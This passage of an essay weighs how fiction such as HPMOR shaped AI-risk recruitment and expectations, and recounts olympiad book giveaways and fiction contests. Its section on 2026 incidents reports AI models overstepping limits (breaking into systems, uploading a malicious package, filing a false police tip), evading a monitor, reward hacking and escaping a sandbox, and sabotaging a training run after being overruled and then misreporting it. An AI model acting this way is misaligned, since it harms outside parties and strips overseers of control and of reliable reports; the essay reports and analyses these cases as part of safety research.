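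The experimenters also rarely measured how important people thought an issue was compared with others. This attitude matters most here because someone who leaves another career for alignment has usually decided that AI risk is more important than other problems. Rahmani and colleagues call this kind of outcome a priority and found only four comparisons that measured it, with an average effect of 0.16 (95% interval −0.13 to 0.46). They also found few cases where a story changed someone's values broadly. People mostly changed their minds about the particular issue in the story, while Turner describes a change in how he wanted to live.

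It is also unclear how long the effect of a story lasts. More than half of the studies that Rahmani and colleagues reviewed measured people only once, right after the story. Studies that waited between a week and two years found an average effect of 0.20, compared with 0.27 for immediate measurements. These figures come from different studies, so the small gap between them is weak evidence that the effect lasts. When researchers questioned the same people twice, the effect almost always declined.

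Turner and Sonia Joseph took years to become researchers, and both read arguments about AI along the way. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), stories based on lived experience made people more respectful and trusting toward those they disagreed with, without changing their positions. HPMOR may have worked in a similar way, by making readers willing to hear its author out on a subject that sounded absurd. Asking them about AI on the day they finished the book would have shown no change.

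The experiments may also understate what a long book can do. Green and Brock's students read nine pages, while HPMOR takes about 44 hours at 250 words a minute, and Joseph kept going back to it. When the students rated 15 statements, including "The events in the narrative have changed my life," they had known the story for less than an hour.

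## What false expectations do stories and games leave?

When Yudkowsky tried to explain advanced AI to people in the 2000s, more than half the time the first thing he heard was a question about *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called this mistake generalizing from fictional evidence, which means treating events in a story as if somebody had observed them. LessWrong traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) sets out the full argument. He wrote it before *That Alien Message* and HPMOR, and it applies to both.

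### The author picks the ending

An author chooses how a story ends, so even fifty novels in which an AI destroys the world are not evidence about what AI will do. Authors also favor events that are fun to read about. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's question about when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. Such an extinction may be much more probable than a band of heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would happen too quickly to make an entertaining film.

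Correcting for that bias still leaves a problem, because a story has to follow a single line of events. In Yudkowsky's parody of a story that doesn't, Bob Merkelthud creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword, a 20% chance of being a crowbar and a 45% chance of being a black discus. A forecaster can reasonably assign probabilities like this, but a novelist has to pick one weapon.

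Yudkowsky thinks people treat films such as *The Terminator* as historical cases, as though the events had happened on another planet, even though hardly anyone believes the films show the future. He once caught himself making a similar mistake. In a discussion about whether brain implants would make people much smarter, somebody mentioned Tunç Blumenthal, a technologically advanced traveller in a Vinge novel who doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was making excuses for a fictional character.

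Starting from a film also skips most of the work of forecasting. If the future could go in 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ways, a forecaster would need 98 bits of evidence to narrow them down to four, and only two more to choose among those four. Someone who asks whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is considering a specific future without the 98 bits needed to narrow the possibilities that far. Nobody brings up the other possibilities.

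### Linda the bank teller

Details make a story convincing, but each one makes it less probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the relevant law the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Two events, related or not, can't happen together more often than either one happens. People who judge the combination more probable than one of the events commit the conjunction fallacy.

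The best-known example is Linda, an invented 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and went to anti-nuclear demonstrations. According to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011), 85% of respondents thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. "Feminist" fits the description of Linda so well that people judge how closely each option resembles her instead of how probable it is.

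One objection is that people might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Collins reproduces the reply that the experimenters also tested people who saw only one of the two statements. The feminist bank teller still ranked as more probable, averaging 3.3 compared with 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 is the most probable.

Ease of imagining has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Other students, asked about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, gave a median of 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in that place. Words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily, as does an AI takeover that someone has seen on a screen.

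Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher figure, apparently because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension. Yudkowsky applies this to futurists in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

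Tversky and Kahneman found that people make this error much less often when they think about numbers of cases, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. A reader of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* can likewise imagine 100 possible futures and ask in how many of them the AI starts as a small experiment that one tired researcher leaves running.

### Ten steps and five routes

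Suppose that a takeover story needs ten things to happen, and that each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Every step sounds likely, but the chance of all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. A reader who nods along at each step can easily finish the story thinking that the ending is probable.

This calculation is easy to abuse. A sceptic who splits the same story into twenty steps and gives each of them 80% gets about 1%, even though nothing about the world has changed. Early steps may also make later ones much easier. For example, an AI that already controls a billion devices may have little trouble taking over another. If the first three steps each have an 80% chance and the other seven each have 95%, the whole story has about a 36% chance.

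There is also a reply on behalf of the storytellers, which is that a story shows one route to an outcome that may have several. Gwern's Clippy breaks out through a badly written website, but another AI might persuade somebody to let it out, and a third might have been given the access it needed from the start. With five independent routes, each with a chance of 10.7%, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is

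1 − (1 − 0.107)⁵ ≈ 0.43

The particular story is therefore improbable, while the kind of ending it describes is not far from a coin toss. (The numbers are invented, and the real chance could be far higher or lower.)

"Independent" means that learning that one route is blocked tells us nothing about the other four. That is a lot to assume about AI takeovers, since most of them begin in the same way, with a very capable system that wants something its makers didn't intend. If that never happens, all five routes fail together. The total depends on how many of the ten steps the routes have in common:

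| Steps that all five routes share | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 8 | 17% |
| All 10 | 11% |

If the stories share one step, the total barely changes, but if they share most of their steps, it falls nearly to the chance of a single story. If at most one of the routes can happen, their chances add up, and the total rises from 43% to 54%. Anyone who argues that the risk is high because there are many stories, or dismisses it because one story is far-fetched, should therefore say what the stories have in common.

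### What real models did in 2026

Stories about AI share several expectations that readers in 2010 could not check, but incidents in 2026 make some of them testable. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that was behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch.

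In the oddest case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, it filled in the form to suggest that it might have information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor their rate, so these cases show that persistence happens but not how often.

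Earlier incidents were more serious. In September, Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

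The four break-ins don't look much like the work of a paperclip maximizer, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide. Yet Mythos 5 needed an email address to get to PyPI, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number, so it tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale, because the model's task had nothing to do with making money. Players of *Universal Paperclips* would recognize the pattern. The model then found a free email provider and stopped looking for money, which those players might not expect.

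### One AI, all at once

*Universal Paperclips*, *Friendship Is Optimal* and *That Alien Message* each pit one mind, or one civilization acting as one, against people who have nothing comparable. *Red Heart* has the world's first artificial general intelligence. Gwern's story includes a rival, LevAIthan, but it can only give advice. The main exception is *Crystal Society*, which has competing minds.

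The expectation of a lone AI fits the four break-ins, in each of which a single copy of Claude worked by itself and never tried to coordinate with others. But it leaves out the many models from competing companies that are in use at the same time, some of which developers use to watch the rest. This monitoring doesn't automatically make people safer, because a model can mislead its monitor, which can't happen in a story with only one AI. Anthropic later ran new monitors over the break-ins, including one type that reads a model's written reasoning. That type caught the others but would have missed Mythos 5, because the model's insistence that everything was a simulation also convinced the monitor.

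The sudden takeover is a more complicated case, because Yudkowsky's essay criticizes films for showing the opposite, a long struggle in which robot armies beat humanity. He contrasts this with a superintelligence "snapping nanotechnological fingers". In his own *That Alien Message*, the takeover lasts three days by the aliens' clock, and Gwern allows weeks. Readers who came to expect a fast takeover instead of a long struggle had not observed either.

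Real models have so far caused trouble in small amounts, which has given people several warnings before any disaster, more than the characters in most of these stories get. The runs behind the four break-ins lasted about 10 to 34 hours and ended with some stolen data, some deleted records and a lot of embarrassment. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe.

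However, evidence about today's models can't refute a claim about much more capable ones. The stories are also right that people may not be looking. One of the break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The Philadelphia police didn't learn until October about a July tip that their website had marked as spam.

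### A goal in one sentence

The goals "make paperclips" and "satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies" are both short, and so is the founder's rule in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A reader of these stories could well conclude that alignment means finding the right sentence to give an AI.

Real language models instead learn whatever their training tasks reward, including cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that flawed training tasks, which a model can cheat on or can't solve honestly, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. When the company froze its training tasks for about a month that spring, it flagged over 10% of them for various problems.

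Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. The resulting model strongly pursued high scores. In simulations, it broke out of the sealed environment meant to contain it, attacked other companies' computers and tampered with its own reward. Gwern's HQU resembles this model fairly well, unlike CelestAI.

Short instructions still matter. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when told in some tests to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective", was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants. In the four break-ins, no prompt listed which systems the model was allowed to attack, an omission similar to Voldemort's when he forgot to forbid Harry's silence. Anthropic now asks testers to write the order "You should not access the internet" instead of the claim "You do not have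 internet access", because the claim may turn out to be false.

A maximizer is also consistent. It makes the same choice every time because it always wants the same thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail like this or by taking nonsensical actions that don't further any goal. They run a model repeatedly on the same task and split its errors into bias, which is the same mistake every time, and variance, which changes from run to run:

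error-incoherence = error from variance ÷ total error

A travel assistant that always books its owner's flight a day late would score close to 0, and one that picks a different wrong day each time would score close to 1. The effect of model size on this score varies between experiments, so larger models won't necessarily become consistent. Hägele and colleagues expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

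The break-ins fit this only partly. Mythos 5 pursued its exercise determinedly for hours, and in later reruns it stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous. Another model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped its attack as soon as it realized that its target was real. That is weak evidence of good character, because the same model kept attacking in most reruns started from points partway through the original run.

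### Cold machines and human motives

Film robots tend to hate people, or at least want to rule them. Yudkowsky's example is the Borg, the villains of *Star Trek*, who make viewers expect anyone with a brain implant to be cold and wear black leather. Most stories in the LessWrong tradition were written to counter such portrayals. CelestAI doesn't resent anyone, and the player of *Universal Paperclips* destroys humanity without anger.

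Some readers may have learned this lesson too well, because real models often behave in ways that look quite human. Anthropic calls one fault in the break-ins biased reasoning, which means reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. People can reason this way too when they want a project to continue, whereas a pure maximizer of captured flags would have no need to persuade itself that carrying on was justified.

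Models also act on what look like moral objections. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from six companies into simulated workplaces. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro works for a laboratory that plans to train away part of a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini believes this includes the model's ability to withdraw consent. After the project lead overrules its objections, Gemini replaces a crucial file with zeros so that the training changes nothing. It then reports success and admits what it did only when the lead asks directly. Gemini intervened in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. Several other models also intervened, but they nearly always told the team.

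Lynch and colleagues wrote the scenarios, deliberately searched for interesting failures and adjusted the details until they found some, so these results shouldn't be treated as observations of ordinary office life. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) raised a similar doubt about an Anthropic experiment in which Claude kept reporting a safety problem after a fictional version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. These experiments are partly fiction, with invented colleagues and a planted temptation. Unlike novelists, however, the researchers choose the situation and leave the ending to the model, and they can run the same scenario twenty times and count how often each ending occurs.

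Human-looking actions also don't prove human motives. Models learn from human writing, so a model that sabotages an experiment will probably write about it as a principled employee might. Whatever the model's motives, that behavior is enough to undermine predictions that assume an AI will coldly maximize a goal.

### The one person who solves it

Harry's escape from the graveyard, Hanna's CelestAI and the mission in *Red Heart* each depend on one gifted person. Such plots encourage readers to see themselves as heroes. They also suggest that there is a single hidden flaw that someone clever enough will find.

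Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and couldn't find one. The rate of such reasoning had fallen in newer models, perhaps because of better training tasks. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 did serious harm in about 80% of runs and two newer models in about 30%, which is a large improvement but far from a solution.

Anthropic's response to the break-ins was slower and less dramatic than most fiction. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for further break-ins, and Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some flawed training tasks had stayed in use because reviewers dismissed the alarms about them as false. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, also agreed to investigate. One person's idea can still matter a great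 deal in research, but these failures came from wrong settings, missed transcripts and inadequate procedures, and it took many people to find them.

### Did fiction choose the research problems?

Critics can plausibly argue that stories and games gave people false expectations about alignment work. Someone who learned about AI from CelestAI and the paperclip maximizer would naturally want to work on writing down a safe goal, containing a highly intelligent AI or getting a machine to accept being switched off. That person would be less likely to think of checking thousands of training tasks for loopholes, which is where Anthropic now finds many of the problems. Iceman made a similar objection to MIRI.

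The dates don't support a simple version of this charge. The paperclip maximizer appeared in a paper more than ten years before Lantz's game, and coherent extrapolated volition appeared in one more than ten years before HPMOR's mirror. Gwern and Harms also started from existing research. In each case, a paper described the problem first, with premises that a critic could attack one at a time, and the story or game made it better known.

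The older problems also remain more relevant than the critics suggest. Hägele and colleagues think their results make it relatively more important to study models that exploit flaws in their training and goals that people have specified badly, which is what goes wrong for Hanna.

This doesn't rule out fiction's influence. A thought experiment in a philosophy paper is also a very short story whose author chose the ending, and nobody had observed Bostrom's paperclip machine either. Even if the problems came from papers, stories could have affected how many people chose each one. To test that, someone would have to compare the problems HPMOR's recruits worked on with those of other researchers who entered the field in the same years, and nobody seems to have done so.

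If recruits' expectations were skewed, the plots of the stories probably caused little of it. People recruited through HPMOR got their ideas about AI after finishing the book, so Yudkowsky's essays are a much more likely source of any bias than the novel's plot.

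## What came of giving the books to olympiad winners?

By 2019, some of the people HPMOR had drawn in were helping to decide which projects got money, and one applicant wanted to give away more copies of it. That spring the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), through which effective altruists pay for work on AI risk and similar problems, recommended $28,000 for printed sets. They were for medallists at two mathematics competitions for high-school students, the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) of 2019 in Kyiv and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) of 2020 in St Petersburg. The applicant, Mikhail Yagudin, planned on about 650 recipients:

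$28,000 ÷ 650 ≈ $43 each

Yagudin called $43 an upper bound. He expected the EGMO sets to cost $34 to $40 and the IMO sets less.

The Long-Term Future Fund never paid for the books. Its managers could only recommend a grant, which the Centre for Effective Altruism had to approve. According to the fund's official record, *April 2019* (2019), a private donor paid for them before the Centre had decided.

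### The case for the grant

Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the recommendation, said that a substantial number of the top people in his community had come in through HPMOR or credited it with their approach to their work. They included some of that round's other grantees and some members of the committee. He also thought the book was unusually good at showing from the inside how a scientific thinker reasons, and that its solvable plot gave readers practice in treating the universe as something they could understand.

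Like the referral surveys, this testimony starts with people who joined the field. Habryka put the book's readership at hundreds of thousands. If 100 of 300,000 readers became alignment researchers (both figures are invented), 650 more readers would produce about 0.2 of a researcher at the same rate. The plan therefore depended on medallists being much more likely than ordinary readers to join the field.

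Habryka had reasons to think olympiad winners were good recipients. Olympiads select strongly for intelligence, and the winners hadn't yet chosen a university or a career. Anyone the book inspired could look to existing summer camps for mathematically gifted students, such as SPARC, where Habryka had found the students ambitious and generous. A commenter cited research in which IMO gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as PhD graduates of the top ten American mathematics programmes. That is good evidence of the winners' talent, but it doesn't show that they would want to work on AI.

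He called the team the weakest link in the argument because he didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him.

### "Feels right"

The longest objection on the EA Forum was that the grant felt right but lacked "evidence and careful analysis". The critic wrote that if the aim was to interest medallists in effective altruism, there were cheaper books that were actually about it, and the philosopher Peter Singer's TED talk was free. The critic also argued that medallists were the teenagers who least needed help with reasoning, if teaching that was the aim. The critic later clarified that the books might well do some good, but that there was little reason to believe they would do more than the alternatives.

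Habryka and others replied that nobody was choosing among books. Some of the olympiads' organizers had read HPMOR and were happy to give it as a prize, and they would probably have seen an introduction to effective altruism as advocacy. Defenders also thought that winning an olympiad doesn't teach people to think clearly about vague, important questions. Habryka said the aim wasn't to recruit the winners into effective altruism. This seems hard to reconcile with the plan to add a leaflet and with Yagudin's application, which promised that communities of effective altruists and rationalists could "establish initial contact" with gifted students.

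The critic was right about the evidence, but it would have been very hard to get. The grant cost about as much as Turner's, so it would arguably have paid for itself if it brought in one good researcher who would otherwise have done something else. That requires a success rate of only 1 in 650. With exactly that rate, the chance that all 650 sets bring in nobody is

(1 − 1/650)⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.37

So a giveaway that was worth its price on average would still fail completely more than a third of the time, and a single success could be luck. One grant can't show whether such giveaways are worth the money. A survey of the medallists could have answered easier questions, such as how many of them opened the first volume.

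Some commenters liked the idea but objected to the size of the full set, which runs to about 2,000 pages. One guessed that it weighed two kilograms and would be a nuisance to receive unasked. Others suggested a booklet of the first 17 chapters. Habryka answered that a booklet would feel like a much smaller prize. He had lent his own printed set to at least five people, perhaps one of whom would have read the story from a link. Yagudin had no time to compare the two options before the olympiad in Kyiv.

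### The closing party in Kyiv

Joseph Myers, who handled IT at the olympiad and travelled with the British team, described the handout in *Observations on EGMO 2019* (Myers, 2019). The organizers went round the closing party with boxes, checking countries off a list and giving each team leader four hardback volumes for every medallist. The British leaders got sixteen. Myers felt sorry for any student whose suitcase already weighed 19.9 kilograms against a limit of 20, though the British team's luggage passed. He attributed the gift to a "mysterious entity" trying to recruit medallists to its cause with "its movement's foundational text".

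EGMO lists 196 contestants and 112 medals for that year. Yagudin had expected about 200 recipients in Kyiv, so he seems to have budgeted for every contestant, but only the medallists got books. At his estimated price, 112 sets would have cost between $3,800 and $4,500, a small part of the $28,000.

It is less clear what happened to the rest. The 2020 olympiad had a broadcast closing ceremony, and in *Important information about the winners of the Mariam Mirzakhani awards* (2020), IMO 2020 promised to post those winners their prize, a commemorative book about St Petersburg. There is no similar public account of anyone posting HPMOR, and posting four hardbacks to each of several hundred teenagers around the world would have cost far more than handing them out at a party.

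Nobody has published a result for the Kyiv books either. Habryka had wanted to see how they did before giving books to other competitions. Sempere (2021), an outside reviewer, judged in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* that 11 of 23 grants had gone at least as well as expected, but published only two individual assessments, to avoid embarrassing the other grantees. One concerns Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. Sempere estimated the cost at about seven cents a view, and noted that the important outcome is whether viewers become researchers or donors, which is hard to measure. A set of HPMOR costs hundreds of times as much as a view, and the recipient might spend weeks reading it or leave it unread for years.

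### Twenty-one thousand sets

A much larger giveaway in Russia had nothing to do with the grant. Mikhail Samin and his team raised 11 million rubles from the public to print a Russian translation, a national crowdfunding record according to prog.world's *We give the book "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking"*. They printed 21,000 sets of three hardbacks, which comes to about 524 rubles a set, or around $8 at the time. They couldn't sell any for copyright reasons, and the opposition politician Alexei Navalny's organization helped audit the campaign to make sure it was non-commercial. In 2019, Habryka was reassured because he believed Yagudin was coordinating with this team. Samin has since said that Yagudin wasn't, and that he himself was surprised to learn of the grant.

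Samin began sending sets of the books to olympiad winners in December 2022. Recipients had to have won a national or international contest in a subject such as mathematics, informatics or biology, and to fill in a form. The form came with recommendations from people they might respect, including a literary critic and a coach of Moscow's mathematics team. Delivery inside Russia cost about $5, compared with $40 to $100 abroad. He hurried because a new law restricted mentions of LGBTQ people in books, and he couldn't tell whether HPMOR was at risk.

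By January 2025, as Samin (2025), in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, reported, about 1,500 winners had their books. More than 60 of them were medallists at the IMO or its counterpart in informatics, the IOI. His figures account for nearly the whole printing:

| Where the sets went, to January 2025 | Sets | Share of the printing |
|---|---|---|
| People who had backed the campaign | about 11,000 | 52% |
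| Public libraries that asked for them | 2,126 | 10% |
| Olympiad winners | about 1,500 | 7% |
| Others, including computer science students (by subtraction) | about 400 | 2% |
| Still in storage | about 6,000 | 29% |

The books were meant to be only the first step. In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, Samin described a plan for winners to read the story, pick up some of its values and pass it to friends. Emails would then introduce them to effective altruism and to problems such as AI risk. Samin had the winners' addresses, but neither he nor anyone else in the Russian-speaking community had time to do this. In two years the winners received one email, to let those still at school know about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. A couple of them became fellows.

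This is a poor test of the book, because winners had so little to go on to after reading it. Habryka had favoured mathematicians partly because there were camps they could attend afterwards. In Russia, most organizers of local effective altruism groups had left the country and the groups had moved online, so a winner who finished the third volume in 2023 and wanted to act on it had to find the next step alone.

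Samin argued that a Russian speaker who understood AI risk should go through the list of medallists by hand and offer the promising ones a call. He thought this would be a slightly better use of time than research for most alignment researchers who could do it. An easy way to measure the effect of follow-up would be to invite a random half of the 1,500 to an introductory course and compare the two halves a year later. This would not measure the effect of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, since all of them have the book. About 250 of the first 400 recipients also asked for *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about alignment, and if one of them becomes an alignment researcher, Russell's book may have had more influence.

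### Ten out of ten

In May 2026 Samin asked Claude to turn the project's reader data into a web page. Over half of the people who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10.

This is a very good score for a 2,000-page fan fiction. But the olympiad winners had asked for the books, some after reading the story online, so many already knew they would like it. Readers who gave up early also had less reason to answer the survey. A random sample of medallists, like those who were handed sixteen volumes at a party, would probably be less enthusiastic.

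Even an unbiased rating would measure only enjoyment. To find out whether the giveaway changed any careers, someone would have to ask recipients what they study or work on now and compare them with equally good medallists who never got a set. The first recipients were at school or university in late 2022, so hardly any of them could have been established researchers by 2026.

Samin still had about 5,500 sets in storage, only 500 or so fewer than sixteen months earlier. At that pace, clearing the rest would take about fifteen years.

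### What medallists and organizers say

A few people of the kind Samin wanted to reach commented on the 2025 thread. One IMO medalist, who had got into AI safety partly because of reading HPMOR ten years before, called the plan extremely reasonable. Another was glad that no grant money had gone into the printing, but didn't think olympiad winners were an especially useful audience and saw no value in giving the story to potential alignment researchers.

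The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, since the first is a personal history and the second is an opinion about a policy. Both could be right if the book influences a few medallists a lot and most not at all. The first medallist read the story around 2015, years before either giveaway, so that account is evidence for the book's influence rather than for the value of sending it to people. A winner with the same tastes today may well have found the book before being sent a copy.

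Samin's claim is much stronger. Anecdotally, he wrote, "approximately everyone" of Russian origin now working on AI safety got into it because of HPMOR. He added that an IOI gold medallist had contacted him a few days earlier while working through ARENA, a training course in alignment engineering. He is well placed to know, but people who came in through HPMOR are also the ones who would write to him, and someone who entered the field through a machine-learning degree in Zurich would have no reason to. In the earlier post he had said only that *most* Russian effective altruists came in through HPMOR and then the Sequences. There are presumably few enough people of Russian origin in AI safety that somebody could ask each of them.

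If he is even roughly right, the free online translation deserves most of the credit. Most people working in the field by January 2025 had started before the first parcels went out.

### 196 copies in India

Aditya Arpitha Prasad, a doctoral student in Bangalore who was organizing talks on AI safety, hoped to hand out 300 to 600 copies. *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), about the grants programme run by Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions leaving some applications to an "impact market", in which people buy shares in a charitable project and may be repaid later if it goes well. Prasad's application seems to have been one of these. Prasad's account on the funding site Manifund shows eight purchases of $10 to $500, totalling $1,000, rather than a single award.

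One buyer put in $50 but wondered whether people who love HPMOR are the people alignment needs, and whether the book might put others off. Samin doubted that printing copies for random people was worth the money, and warned that J. K. Rowling now limits printed fan fiction to 25 copies. Prasad thought free books would be acceptable and planned to ask Rowling's agent.

According to the final report in Manifund's *Let the kids read, we need to raise the sanity waterline*, Prasad spent $1,305 on 196 copies, or $6.66 each. These were apparently copies of the first volume only, since he planned to ask readers later whether they wanted the second. Many went to students at two institutes in Delhi after his talks on AI risk. He had expected readers to bring in their friends, but they didn't, and people filled in his survey more slowly than he had hoped. A few loved the book. The project "felt a bit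 forced" at times, and he concluded that it "does not scale easily".

This is the most frankly reported of the three giveaways, and the only one that an organizer decided to stop. Towards the end, Prasad had switched to better printing and to giving books out at elite universities and effective altruism events, where he thought they did more good because people were already close to being interested. These readers were more receptive, but they were also the most likely to have found alignment without him.

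### Asking teenagers

Many of the recipients were teenagers. Habryka liked that they were "young and highly flexible", but that is also the reason to be careful with them. He thought it would be wrong to press high-school students to join effective altruism, and he relied on the olympiads' experience of protecting minors. But Yagudin said he hadn't approached the organizers as an effective altruist because of the reputational risks, and organizers can't judge a gift properly without knowing what it is for. The Russian team handled this better, since students had to ask for the books and the announcement named both effective altruism and the alignment problem. One forum member still saw Samin's plan to contact the winners afterwards as a "cult tactic" for picking out valuable targets. Samin replied that he wanted capable people to hear about the problem and judge for themselves whether to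 work on it. That is a fair aim, but a sixteen-year-old who requests a free Harry Potter story may not expect a stranger to call about human extinction, and the team could easily mention the call on the request form.

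## What happened when funders paid for AI-risk fiction?

Few people have time for a book as long as HPMOR, so in September 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism offered prizes for shorter stories. Gertler (2021) announced the prizes in *EA Forum Creative Writing Contest*, asking for stories that people could read in one sitting and that might make them want to learn more about effective altruism. He wrote that plenty of rationalist fiction already contained such ideas but tended to spread them over dozens of chapters.

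HPMOR was still the model. Gertler mentioned its note telling readers to learn what Harry knows from the Sequences, and he hoped for stories with a similar note about the movement's online courses. He also suggested a story about AI risk "catchy enough to finally knock out paperclips".

### Witches and golems

Gertler wanted entries posted on the forum, but writers who sell their work pointed out that magazines count that as publication. One science-fiction writer explained that few magazines buy reprints, and those that do usually pay about a seventh as much. A story that lost the contest could therefore become almost worthless. Gertler added a private entry form and, after a month, with two weeks to go, had counted 44 submissions.

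The $10,000 first prize went to one of the private entries, *The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing* by atb (Gertler, 2021, *Creative Writing Contest*). In the opening, Death comes for a witch who has spun a spell like a spider's web as a trap. Death stops to admire the web, then politely tells her that it won't work. The opening is good, but it has nothing to do with AI, and the story did not replace the paperclip example.

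A smaller contest in 2023 asked for fables about AI specifically. Its organizer, Damon, writes a rationalist Pokémon story and had been a judge in 2021. He thinks fiction is powerful because an absorbed reader can "download what it's like to be that sort of person", which is close to Alex Turner's account of HPMOR. According to *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners*, he received 33 to 40 entries, depending on how one counts, and participants at a writing retreat wrote about 21 more pieces.

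*The King and the Golem*, in which a king looks for something he can trust, won the first prize of $1,500. The judges liked how it treated the difficulty of verifying that a person, a tool or a belief is trustworthy, and noted that it also shows the consequences of trusting nothing. Verifying trustworthiness is a central problem in alignment, and a reader of the story can follow it without knowing any machine learning.

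The author, Richard Ngo, worked at OpenAI. Second prize went to Alexander Wales, who had written about Skynet's utility function ten years earlier. Both writers already knew about AI risk before the contest, though it may still have produced good fables.

### Cheerfulness in the rules

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, has funded more of this material than anyone else. It began with the *Worldbuilding competition*, which ended in 2022 and offered up to $100,000 for plausible, attractive visions of 2045 in which artificial general intelligence has existed for at least five years. The competition drew 144 teams from 44 countries.

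The rules required each team to imagine a world that was "not dystopian", had seen no major wars or global catastrophes, and had an uneasy balance among the great powers. Entrants who had thought hard about AI and found such a world unlikely had to put that conclusion aside. Each team also wrote two short stories about a day in somebody's life, answered a set of questions, made a piece of art or music, and supplied a timeline with two invented events for every year.

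A full timeline of 23 years has 46 events. If each had a 90% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of the whole timeline would be

0.9⁴⁶ ≈ 0.008

or less than 1%. FLI says plainly that worldbuilding is not prediction, so this is no objection to the contest. The exercise can still show whether somebody's hopes fit together. But a reader who finishes one of these detailed, cheerful worlds and feels that the future will probably be fine has made the mistake about Linda the bank teller, with a happier ending.

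According to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), second prize went to a joint team from two Cambridge research centres, one of which studies existential risk. Here too, some of the money went to people who already worked on such risks professionally.

In 2026 much richer sponsors took up the hopeful approach. Google, the prize foundation XPRIZE and the talent company Range Media Partners launched the Future Vision XPRIZE for "optimistic sci-fi". Fortune (2026) put its value at $3.5 million, most of it to turn one three-minute trailer or short film into a feature. In XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, the organizers point out that *Star Trek* had handheld communicators and voice assistants long before engineers did. (It also had teleportation.)

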